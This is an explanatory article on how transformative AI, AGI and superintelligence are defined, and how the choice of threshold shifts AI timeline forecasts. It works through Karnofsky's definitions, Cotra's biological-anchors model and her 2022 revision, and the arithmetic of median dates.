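# What counts as transformative AI, and how the choice of threshold affects forecasts, the timing of risk and alignment work

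## What does "transformative AI" mean, and how does it differ from AGI and superintelligence?

Transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky (2016) set out the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. The established terms, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence", both compare a machine with a human mind. Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority and wanted to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply, so Karnofsky defined TAI by its effect on the world.

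Much of the interest in the term comes from forecasting, where the definition determines which event forecasters are trying to predict. The threshold is the condition that an AI system or its effects must meet to fit the definition. AI will normally meet a lower threshold sooner. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, plan around the predicted dates.

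Forecasters who use different thresholds can sound further apart than they are. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted a discussion between two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Those are different events. The two men also gave odds on a single event, an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50, and they agreed that the difference was not huge. (An intelligence explosion starts from a feedback loop: AI improves AI research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI improves the research further. If the loop is strong enough, AI progress speeds up by itself.)

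### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky began by asking which developments in history had been the most significant and whether AI could compare. He chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions, arguing that both permanently changed the nature of civilisation and were driven mainly by new technology that people developed by applying their intelligence. Because two such events had occurred in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, he rejected the idea that another would be unprecedented or impossible. He roughly defines transformative AI as AI that "precipitates a transition" on that scale or a larger one.

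He admitted that this leaves a great deal to judgement, and he added a more detailed version. Under it, AI is transformative if at least one of these conditions holds:

- AI systems can do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing some technology that people later credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
- AI systems can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of total world wages, or both.
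- A technology that itself consists of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

In the condition about scientists, "without human help" describes an ability and does not predict how laboratories will work. Karnofsky thought that scientists and AI systems might well make faster progress together. He worded the condition this way to distinguish such systems clearly from the AI of 2016. The clause about credit is harder to apply. Nobody can know which technology drove a revolution until it is well under way, so an observer could watch AI systems do all the work of a research institute and still not know whether they met the condition.

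The condition about jobs and wages is easier to check. It refers to the tasks of 2016, so it stays fixed, whereas a condition about "current" jobs would change as machines took over old occupations and people moved into new ones. It also sets separate thresholds for jobs and wages. Office work earns a large share of the world's wages, while farm and manual work accounts for a large share of its jobs, so a system confined to a computer could conceivably meet the wage threshold but fall far short of the jobs threshold.

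Neither version strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the detailed version would quite likely meet the rough one. He based his forecast on the detailed version, and put the chance of TAI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10 percent or more.

### AGI, high-level machine intelligence and superintelligence

Karnofsky compared his term with three others. He used Wikipedia's definition of AGI at the time, a hypothetical machine that can do any intellectual task people can. He quoted a definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI experts, as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Later surveys define HLMI much more strictly, as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as an intellect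 that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest.

Karnofsky meant TAI to be, for the most part, less restrictive than any of these. A machine that fits one of the three descriptions could do most jobs, so it would probably satisfy his condition about jobs and wages. But AI that fits none of them might still change the world through a few domains while remaining incapable in the rest. He imagined systems that analyse the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments, and so speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. He also imagined software that greatly expands surveillance by taking over the work of interpreting large amounts of data. Neither example would require consciousness, emotions or most human skills.

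He gave two reasons for defining the term so broadly. The benefits and risks of such systems could differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention. His forecast also relied on many possible routes to TAI, some of which do not require reproducing most functions of the human brain.

The qualifier "for the most part" is needed because TAI is less restrictive than AGI about abilities but, in the rough version, more restrictive about effects. A laboratory could build an AGI that never becomes transformative because it costs too much to run or governments forbid its use.

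AGI has several definitions. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is easier to meet than the Wikipedia definition in that it requires "most" work rather than "any" task, but harder in that the systems must do better than people and much economically valuable work is physical. A machine that had mastered mathematics, law and programming but lacked a competent robot body might meet the Wikipedia definition but not OpenAI's.

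OpenAI has not kept to one wording for AGI. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but did not define AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates the charter to 2018 and presents the new principles as a turn from the future towards the present.

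Superintelligence is still the most demanding of these terms, and by late 2026 the heads of leading laboratories were using it in proposals for regulation. According to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on superintelligence that regulators would set relative to human abilities and could revise over time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, aimed his proposal at "full recursive self-improvement", in which a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor does the same. He said this does not exist yet but is possible in the near future.

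Full recursive self-improvement, Amodei's phrase, is a process, a feedback loop with no people in it, whereas superintelligence is a level of ability. It is also stricter than AI research automation, in which AI systems do most of the research and engineering behind better AI but people may still direct the work.

### How large a change, and by what date

Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who encountered the definition in Karnofsky's 2016 post misunderstood it. He partly blamed talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the scale he had in mind, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any other in the charts, including those around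 the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars. The second and third industrial revolutions also look small beside it. He left out the agricultural revolution because most of it happened before recorded history.

In a footnote to his post, Muehlhauser claimed a decent chance that developments in AI over the next few decades would more or less lock in an impact of this size, but not that the impact would necessarily be visible by then. He compared this to 1810, when the eventual effect of the industrial revolution may already have been certain although most of it still lay ahead. On this reading, a forecast of TAI predicts when the impact is locked in, so TAI could arrive in a year when the growth figures look ordinary. However, nobody can observe lock-in directly, and even with two centuries of hindsight Muehlhauser wrote only "may have been" about 1810.

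Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, replaced the historical comparison with a number. In an interview with Daniel Filan about her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, she defined the transition as growth ten times faster than today's, so that the world economy doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25. The report forecasts TAI from the computation needed to train a model, which she estimated by comparison with the brain and evolution.

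If an economy doubles every *T* years, its annual growth rate is 2^(1/*T*) − 1. A doubling time of 25 years means growth of a little under 3 percent a year, and a doubling time of 2.5 years means about 32 percent. Over 25 years, the slower economy doubles once, while the faster one doubles ten times and reaches 1,024 times its original size.

A jump in growth would have some historical precedent. Cotra later told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that frontier economies now grow by about 2 percent a year, compared with perhaps 0.1 percent in 3000 BC. She added that people who expect slower change tend to find such ancient estimates too unreliable to use, but they agree with those who expect faster change that the Industrial Revolution greatly increased growth.

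Filan raised the problem that any definition of this sort leaves open what the program looks like and what it does. Cotra replied that she and her colleagues had intended this, because they wanted to avoid arguments about whether the AI would be one unified program or many, or whether it could love. She conceded that the definition was not concrete, and for the forecast she used a proxy, the "transformative model", which is a single trained model that would cause the transition if people deployed many copies of it everywhere.

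As a reference point she imagined a virtual human, able to do what a remote worker does about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thought a virtual human would be enough for TAI but probably not necessary, since a transformative model could have gaps in its abilities and be far better than people at other things. Her forecast date is the date when someone can afford the computation to train such a model. Economic growth would accelerate only afterwards, once people had put the model to use. (In 2022 she adopted a lower threshold, the automation of most AI research.)

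Cotra also told Filan that if she had found no plausible route to TAI within 30 years, Open Philanthropy would have cared more about slow, broad projects, such as work with high-school students. It would have had less reason to talk to the machine learning researchers of the day and more reason to talk to people whose children might be doing AI research 25 or 30 years later.

### Three levels of transformation

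Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) pointed out in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that it remained unclear what a change "comparable to" the industrial revolution would look like. They also found "transformative" used much more loosely. One scholar applied it to any AI between a system for a single narrow task and superintelligence, and consultancies and the White House applied it to changes already under way.

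They drew their distinctions from economic history. Every transformation, on their account, involves practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources. Societies could not give up electricity now without catastrophic loss of life, and nuclear weapons permanently altered the calculations of great powers. Transformations differ in breadth (how many areas of life they reach) and in extremity (how large the change is). Electricity had a broader effect than nuclear weapons because it reached almost every part of life, but it did not shift the long-run measures of human well-being as the industrial revolution did.

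On this basis, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed three levels. Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. They thought wider use of existing surveillance tools might be enough to reach this level. Transformative AI, in their sense, could change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and one sign of it would be a widespread rise in productivity. Radically transformative AI could radically change the measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

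Karnofsky's TAI corresponds to the top level, radically transformative AI, not the middle level, which is also called transformative AI. Someone who expects AI to be as important as electricity is describing the middle level, which falls short of Karnofsky's standard.

It is unclear whether AI would pass through the levels in order. Steam power began as a single technology and helped start a revolution, but nuclear weapons did not directly lead to broader change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allow that a radical change could come without a smaller one first to serve as a warning. They also note that radical changes seem to have come from clusters of technologies, and that no single technology has clearly produced one alone. AI might be an exception, because one underlying method gives rise to many technologies, from language processing to robotics.

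### Ability, potential and outcome

These definitions differ in what they measure as well as in how high they set the threshold. Capability definitions concern what a system can do, potential definitions concern what it could bring about, and outcome definitions concern what has happened in the world.

| Definition | What must be true | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | The system far exceeds people in virtually all domains | Capability |
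| AGI, strict sense | The system can do any intellectual task a person can | Capability |
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | The system outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Capability |
| TAI, jobs and wages (Karnofsky) | AI can do, at human cost, the tasks behind most jobs or over half of wages in 2016 | Capability |
| Transformative model (Cotra, to Filan) | Many copies, deployed everywhere, would cause the transition | Potential |
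| Three levels (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) | The technology could lead to practically irreversible change | Potential |
| TAI as locked-in impact (Muehlhauser) | The transition is all but certain, though still to come | Between potential and outcome |
| TAI, rough version (Karnofsky) | AI precipitates the transition | Outcome |
| TAI as growth (Cotra, to Filan) | The economy doubles in 2.5 years | Outcome |

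Karnofsky's condition about scientists belongs in more than one row because it combines an ability (doing all the work of research) with an outcome (how the resulting technology is later judged).

Whether a system counts as transformative can depend on the kind of definition used. Suppose that in January 2031 a laboratory finishes training a system that can do, unaided and for about the price of human labour, the tasks that earned 60 percent of the world's wages in 2016. The laboratory keeps the system on its own servers while regulators examine it, and no customer has access. The system already meets Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages, but it fails Cotra's growth test because the economy is still doubling every 25 years or so.

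Its potential is harder to judge. Cotra's proxy assumes that copies are running everywhere, in which case the system probably passes. But if the world had only enough computer chips to run 100,000 copies, they would match the workforce of one large company and would not double the world economy in 2.5 years. Whether the system "could" transform the world therefore depends on whether we also assume enough chips. A definition based on potential always rests on some such assumption, and its users seldom state it.

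Now suppose the regulators approve the system in 2032, chip factories expand, and the economy reaches the faster growth rate in 2037. Two forecasters who agreed on every fact about the technology could then both have been right, one giving 2031 under a capability definition and the other 2037 under an outcome definition. Muehlhauser's date would fall somewhere between the two, perhaps when no government could still reverse the decision.

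AI could also be transformative without being AGI. A surveillance system of the kind Karnofsky described might change political life enough to count as transformative, even if it could only interpret video and messages and so met no definition of AGI.

Outcome definitions describe what most people care about, but the evidence that one has been met arrives too late for anyone who wants to prepare. Capability definitions can be tested in advance, but the test may be for the wrong thing. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone refer to a system's potential to cause change because nobody can be certain beforehand what change it will cause.

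Open Philanthropy, which introduced the term, has changed how it defines transformative AI. Karnofsky's rough definition was based on the technology's effects, but Open Philanthropy (2024) described it by ability, as systems that could match or surpass human intelligence. The newer description removes much of the difference between TAI and AGI that Karnofsky had carefully drawn.

### How the word "AGI" weakened

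Speakers do not always keep to a definition, even one they have just heard. In December 2024 *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose moderated a discussion of AI at the newspaper's DealBook Summit in New York, which the newspaper released as a recording, *The A.I. Revolution* (DealBook Summit, 2024). DealBook Summit lists Cotra, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the investor Sarah Guo among the panellists.

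Cotra described the discussion to 80,000 Hours the following year. Roose defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, and asked whether it was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight of the ten panellists raised their hands. A few questions later, he asked whether AI would create or destroy more jobs over the next ten years, and eight of the ten expected it to create more. Cotra was in neither majority, so by her figures at least six of the other nine held both views.

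Someone could hold both views consistently. A machine might be able to do everything a person can and still cost too much to replace many people, or firms might need longer than the few years after 2030 to adopt it. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that when she pressed some of the panellists about the tension, they instead backed away from the definition. They asked what AGI really means, said that we more or less have it already, and complained that people keep moving the goalposts.

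The replies are better evidence than the counts, which rest on Cotra's memory and cover only ten people on a stage. The replies show people using a mild definition just after voting on a very strict one. Cotra thinks the mild sense is harmful because people who believe AGI is already here see that little has changed and conclude that AGI is not very important. They then expect about as much change by 2050 as the world saw between 2000 and 2025. She sees a good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers.

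Both senses were still in use in 2026. In January, Hindustan Times' *Safety vs speed* (2026) defined AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030. In November, at another DealBook Summit panel on the subject, the Neuralink co-founder Max Hodak said that existing models already count as AGI (Constantin, *DealBook AGI panel*, 2026).

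In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra said she expects "top-human-expert-dominating AI" in the early 2030s. The term comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt and means AI that outperforms the best human expert in the relevant field at any task a person can do remotely from a computer.

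## Why did forecasters move the threshold from automating science to automating AI research?

In August 2022 Cotra updated her 2020 forecast, and the first change she listed was to the threshold. When she wrote the 2020 report, she pictured a transformative model as one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, particularly scientific research. By 2022 she thought AI would count as transformative if it automated most of the tasks in machine learning research and engineering and this made AI progress many times faster.

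She argued that automating AI research would bring on a change as large as the industrial revolution almost as quickly as automating all of science would. She did not argue that automating this one small field would itself be that large a change. Her idea of the transition stayed the same, but she had lowered her estimate of the least capable AI that could set it off.

### Two routes to the same transition

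In Cotra's earlier picture, AI first automates science. This gives the world far more scientists, and technological progress enters an explosive feedback loop. Her 2022 picture starts further back:

1. AI systems automate most AI research and development.
2. AI progress enters a feedback loop of its own.
3. The loop produces much better AI, which can automate science and other work.
4. Technological progress as a whole enters the feedback loop of the earlier picture.

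In her deliberately simplified example, human researchers starting in 2035 would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist. If AI developers suddenly arrived that year and made the whole field ten times faster, the work would take about one year, and the AI scientist would arrive in 2036 instead of 2045. A forecaster who wants to predict when AI scientists will arrive should therefore mostly try to predict when AI developers will.

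The delay is the remaining work divided by the speed-up, so if ten years of work remained at the current pace, a threefold speed-up would reduce the delay to three years and four months. Critics dispute how large the speed-up would be, because experiments need computing power as well as researchers.

The idea of a feedback loop in AI research is much older than Cotra's update. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Cotra's loop instead starts with a system that may be good at little except AI research. Karnofsky proposed an intermediate idea in 2021 in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes. It centres on what he called PASTA, meaning AI systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed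 up science and technology. Cotra wrote that her earlier picture was similar to his.

### How biological anchors turn a model into a date

The biological anchors method estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, then forecasts the year in which a developer could afford that much.

Older forecasts had compared computers with the brain more directly. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's operations per second to predict in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra told Filan that forecasts of this type underestimated what it takes to find the right program. A computer as powerful as a brain is of little use without the software, which machine learning developers find by training a model.

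The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. For a neural network about as powerful as the brain, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used this formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

- *F* is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second (for a language model, about three or four words). Cotra's central estimate is 10^16 FLOP.
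- *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. She estimated about 3 × 10^14, assuming roughly the same ratio of computation to parameters as in existing networks.
- *K* × *P*^α is the number of data points needed to train that many parameters. She set the exponent α at about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times as many data points.
- *H* is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that one data point takes up.

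The figure for *F* is ten times her central estimate for the brain, which comes from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. She reasoned that a transformative model could be somewhat less powerful than a brain, which would reduce the figure by a factor of ten, but that human designs tend to be much less efficient than evolved ones. Eyes, for example, are smaller and take fewer resources to produce than cameras of the same resolution.

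Cotra called effective horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. It is how long a model must act, on average, before its developers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A language model can receive feedback on every word it predicts, while a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it wins or loses. A student who works on a hard mathematics problem and then looks up the answer gets feedback after an hour. In natural selection, feedback takes years, until an animal has reproduced or failed to.

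The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. A customer-service call lasts several minutes, but most of what a model has to learn in order to handle one is how to produce sensible English, which it can learn from feedback on each word. Effective horizon length therefore differs from the time horizon that the research organisation METR measures, which is the length of task a finished system can complete.

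A long horizon is also different from noisy feedback. If an image classifier learned only half the time whether its answer was correct, its developers could compensate by processing more images in parallel. They cannot do the same for a robot that has to walk to the kitchen, make coffee and pour it. They must either wait until the end of the sequence for feedback or invent rewards for the steps along the way. Cotra told Filan that horizons had been growing as researchers took on harder problems, from about seven seconds for Atari games in 2015 to five to ten minutes for StarCraft and Dota in 2020. If she had extrapolated only from existing tasks, she would probably have set the horizon too low.

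She considered every value from one second to several years plausible, so she divided the range into three bands and added three estimates of a different kind. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of the report by a research institute that studies trends in AI, gives these central values and weights:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
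| Neural network, short horizon | Data points of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Data points of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Data points of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

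Cotra kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all six estimates are much too low. She told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the exercise and had drawn most of the criticism. Equal weights gave a similar median but quite different odds for the next five or ten years.

The definition of TAI has little direct influence on this table. Epoch AI suspected that Cotra would have used the same anchors with a somewhat different definition. The threshold affects the forecast through judgements about how large the model must be and how long it must wait for feedback. Cotra revised both judgements in 2022.

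### Why AI research needs a less demanding model

Cotra's most obvious reason was that automating one field should be easier than automating all of them, so a smaller model should be enough. In the formula, a smaller model takes less computation to train because it performs fewer operations per second and needs fewer data points. With her exponent, a tenfold reduction in size reduces the training computation by a factor of about 63.

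She also thought that AI development was unusually well suited to training with short horizons, because much of it consists of writing code, which a computer can check within seconds or minutes. In 2020 Cotra had already described how developers might train a coding model on whether its programs run without errors, whether they pass their tests, and how human reviewers rate them. Code-completion tools already existed, including TabNine, which was made by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-2 on about two million files from GitHub. At that time she treated coding as one of several kinds of work that short-horizon models could do, along with customer service and routine office tasks. She guessed that such models could automate, or make far more efficient, more than 5 percent of economically valuable labour, but she did not conclude that this would transform the world.

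Training data is also plentiful. Cotra listed public code, the private code of AI companies, recordings of software engineers' keystrokes, and exercises generated with slightly smaller models. She added that a program contains most of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting behind its result.

In 2020 Cotra expected long effective horizons mainly because a transformative model might have to master unfamiliar skills quickly, as people do. The direct way to train this ability is to give a model thousands of new skills to learn, such as a difficult video game or a new kind of mathematics. Each attempt to learn a skill then counts as one data point, and it might last as long as a person would need to learn the same skill. This possibility raised her estimate of the horizon to several hours.

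By 2022 Cotra had seen little evidence that developers could teach models to learn efficiently with less computing power. Some people cited EfficientZero, which learned Atari games from about two hours of play. Cotra replied that it spent most of that time learning basics that a person grasps in 15 to 60 seconds, such as that the paddle moves from left to right. She would have been more impressed by a model that practised on several games and then learned to play a new one decently within a few hours, or by one that handled language well after reading no more words than a person meets in a lifetime.

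The lower threshold changed her mind. Under the old one, developers had to build systems that learn efficiently before the transition could start. But coding models that learn inefficiently and work on problems close to their training data might still speed up AI research enormously, and the faster research could later produce systems that learn as efficiently as people.

This step is open to doubt. Part of AI research is testing small changes to a network's architecture or training procedure, and a competent programmer with enough computation can test many of them. But inventing a new learning method may require ideas far from anything in an AI's training data. If the useful small changes run out before someone finds such a method, the loop could slow down or stop.

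In a 2025 piece for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described spending more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated their work five out of ten and thought the fundamental problem was that the models do not improve with experience as an employee does. This lengthened his timelines. His objection is stronger against forecasts that ordinary office work will be automated early than against Cotra's revised view, which allows for AI that is poor at learning a new job but very good at writing code. But AI companies also rely on people who learn from months of failed experiments, so the objection applies to AI research too.

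Kokotajlo had another reason to doubt that long horizons would require so much training computation. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion with Cotra and Erdil, he said that combining a lot of training on short tasks with a little on long ones would probably work after perhaps a few years of tinkering. If he is right, the short-horizon estimate applies to the higher threshold too, and lowering the threshold saves less computation than Cotra supposed.

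More recent expectations about coding fit Cotra's argument about feedback. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will complete half of the software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90 percent reliability, the forecast falls to tasks that take people hours or days. The restriction to easily checked tasks matches Cotra's reason for singling out code, while the restriction to tasks that need few new ideas leaves out the part of research that is hardest to automate.

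### An illustration: from three hours to one second

The following illustrative calculation, which is not Cotra's, shows how changing the effective horizon length changes the forecast date.

Take her central figure of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, and assume 3 × 10^13 data points, a round number consistent with the low end of her estimates. If each data point lasts three hours, or 10,800 seconds, training takes

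10^16 × 10,800 × 3 × 10^13 ≈ 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

If each data point lasts one second, training takes 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The shorter horizon reduces the requirement by a factor of 10,800.

To convert this into years we need the rate at which computation becomes affordable. As Epoch AI summarises Cotra's assumptions, algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, and from 2025 spending on the largest training runs doubles every two years. With 2.5 years for algorithms, these rates add up to

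1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3 doublings per year,

or growth of about 2.5 times a year. A factor of 10,800 is 13.4 doublings, and 13.4 divided by 1.3 is a little over ten years. Each factor of ten is worth about two and a half years, and the 63-fold saving from a model one tenth the size is worth between four and five.

In Cotra's full model, the effect would be smaller or larger depending on the date. She spread her probability over many horizons, so a change of view would shift only some of it. She also capped spending at 1 percent of the largest economy's output and expected price improvements to level off eventually. Once growth in compute slows, each tenfold increase takes longer, so lowering the compute requirement brings the forecast forward by more years.

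### The revised probabilities and Cotra's other reasons

Cotra changed her overall probabilities, but she stressed that the new figures were volatile and that she would not be surprised to change them again.

| Probability of TAI | Year in the 2020 forecast | Year in the 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 35% | not given | 2036 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
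| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

The probability of TAI by 2036, the year Karnofsky had used in his 2016 forecast, rose from 15 to 35 percent, which roughly tripled the odds from 0.18 to 0.54. Cotra interpreted this to mean that what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

The new forecast is also more concentrated, with a chance of nearly 4 percent a year between 2036 and 2040 but only 1 percent a year over the next decade. Cotra explained that if TAI had not arrived on schedule, most of the models behind her forecast would probably be wrong, and she would fall back on simple priors under which the probability rises slowly.

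She never said how many of the ten years by which her median moved were due to the threshold alone. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance and put the lower threshold first, which suggests that it mattered most. Her next reason, that efficient learning may be unnecessary, depends on the lower threshold, so the two cannot be cleanly separated even in principle. The others have little to do with the definition:

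- She now put significant weight on the possibility that training a transformative model takes about as much computation as scaling up an ordinary language model to the size of a brain. That corresponds to a horizon of about one second, compared with an average of about 32 seconds in her earlier short-horizon band.
- Her 2020 model extended past trends in hardware, algorithms and spending. She now expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in research, and early AI systems to automate parts of the research themselves.
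- Deep learning had continued to improve with scale. She had already assumed an 80 percent chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would work, so two more years without a wall raised her confidence only modestly.
- On some benchmarks, AI had progressed notably faster than professional forecasters predicted.
- She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At the rates in the illustration, this correction alone is worth about two and a half years.

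Cotra also saw reasons to lengthen her forecast, though she judged them much weaker than the reasons to shorten it. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed, in the Chinchilla result, that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, not to the 0.8 power of that number, as Cotra had assumed. This raises the computation required for a model of fixed, brain-like size. She was also surprised that companies had not commercialised language models more vigorously.

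Cotra discussed the social pressures on her judgement as well. A large revision would make her earlier forecast look worse, which gave her a reason to move too little. On the other hand, most of her friends expected TAI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, although most economists and machine learning researchers would probably have said the latter. The revised numbers are one well-informed person's judgement, and no new run of the 2020 model produced them. (She closed by raising the possibility of rapid alignment research with limited AI systems shortly before dangerous ones exist.)

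### How the method has fared since

By 2026 forecasters could check several of the method's inputs. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that Cotra was right about the assumption her contemporaries disputed most, that AI would keep improving fairly smoothly as developers used more computation. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected a new paradigm to make her calculations irrelevant, but none had arrived. Her estimates of spending and the price of computation were also close.

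Cotra's large mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year. The measured rate was about 200 percent, a doubling every seven or eight months. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown (2020), who retrained successive image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. The computation this took fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate for TAI because she thought progress would be quicker on a narrow benchmark that researchers could optimise directly. Later research showed that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where there is more room for improvement, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

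Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters of Cotra's school expected effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year with all the inputs combined, but that it grew by a factor of 10.7. The expected rate is higher than the 2.5 in the illustration above, probably because Cotra expected spending to rise unusually fast until 2025. At the actual rate, the saving in the illustration moves the date by about four years instead of ten. A lower threshold makes less difference to the date when progress is that fast, because developers reach the higher threshold sooner after the lower one.

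In 2023, Tom Davidson, an AI forecasting researcher, extended Cotra's model by letting AI speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox later put measured rates of progress into Davidson's version and got 2030. A post on Astral Codex Ten treats this as a partial vindication of the method, since correcting a few inputs gives a date close to what many forecasters now expect. But agreement with other forecasts is weak evidence until the event happens. The post also discusses dates for AGI, whereas Cotra's median was for a model that could make the world economy grow ten times faster, so an early AGI would not by itself prove her 2050 date wrong.

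The post also confuses two meanings of "horizon". It argues that METR's measurements already rule out the estimate based on a horizon of seconds, because AI systems can do tasks that take people hours and AGI has still not arrived. But METR measures the length of tasks that trained systems can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the time between pieces of feedback during training. A model trained mostly on second-by-second feedback might complete tasks that take people hours. The short-horizon estimate would fail only if developers trained a model with the estimated amount of computation and the model was not transformative.

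Other forecasters have since moved to thresholds narrower than Cotra's. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when superhuman coders will arrive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses an "Automated Coder", defined as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. The group uses METR's time horizons, rather than comparisons with the human brain, to estimate how much effective computation such a system needs. An Automated Coder need not be able to choose research questions or interpret results, so it could arrive before AI that automates most of AI research.

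## How much does the choice of threshold change the forecast date?

AI that outperforms top human experts at all cognitive work can also do AI research, because AI research is cognitive work. A forecaster therefore can't expect such AI to arrive before AI that automates AI research without contradicting themselves. Whenever meeting a higher threshold implies meeting a lower one, AI must meet the lower one first or both at once. The probability that AI has met the lower threshold by any given year must therefore be at least as high as the probability that it has met the higher one.

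For some pairs of thresholds, such as TAI and AGI, neither implies the other, so a forecaster can expect either one first without contradiction.

### Why median dates do not add up

Forecasters usually report a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The median for a higher threshold is usually later than the median for a lower one plus the median gap between them.

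Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will automate AI research in 2028, 2030 or 2035, with equal probability. She expects expert-level AI to follow one, two or six years later, again with equal probability and regardless of when research automation arrives. Her median for research automation is 2030 and her median gap is two years, which add up to 2032. But expert-level AI could arrive in any of nine equally likely ways:

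| Research automation arrives in | Gap of 1 year | Gap of 2 years | Gap of 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2034 |
| 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2036 |
| 2035 | 2036 | 2037 | 2041 |

Only four of the nine dates fall in 2032 or earlier, and the median is the fifth date in order, 2034. The two medians are therefore four years apart, although the median gap is only two years. Expert-level AI comes early only if both steps go quickly, and the slow cases lie further from the middle than the fast ones.

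Averages do add up. The average date for research automation is 2031 and the average gap is three years, so the average date for expert-level AI is 2034. However, a forecaster who thinks the event might never happen has no average date to report, though she can still give a median if she thinks the event is more likely than not to happen.

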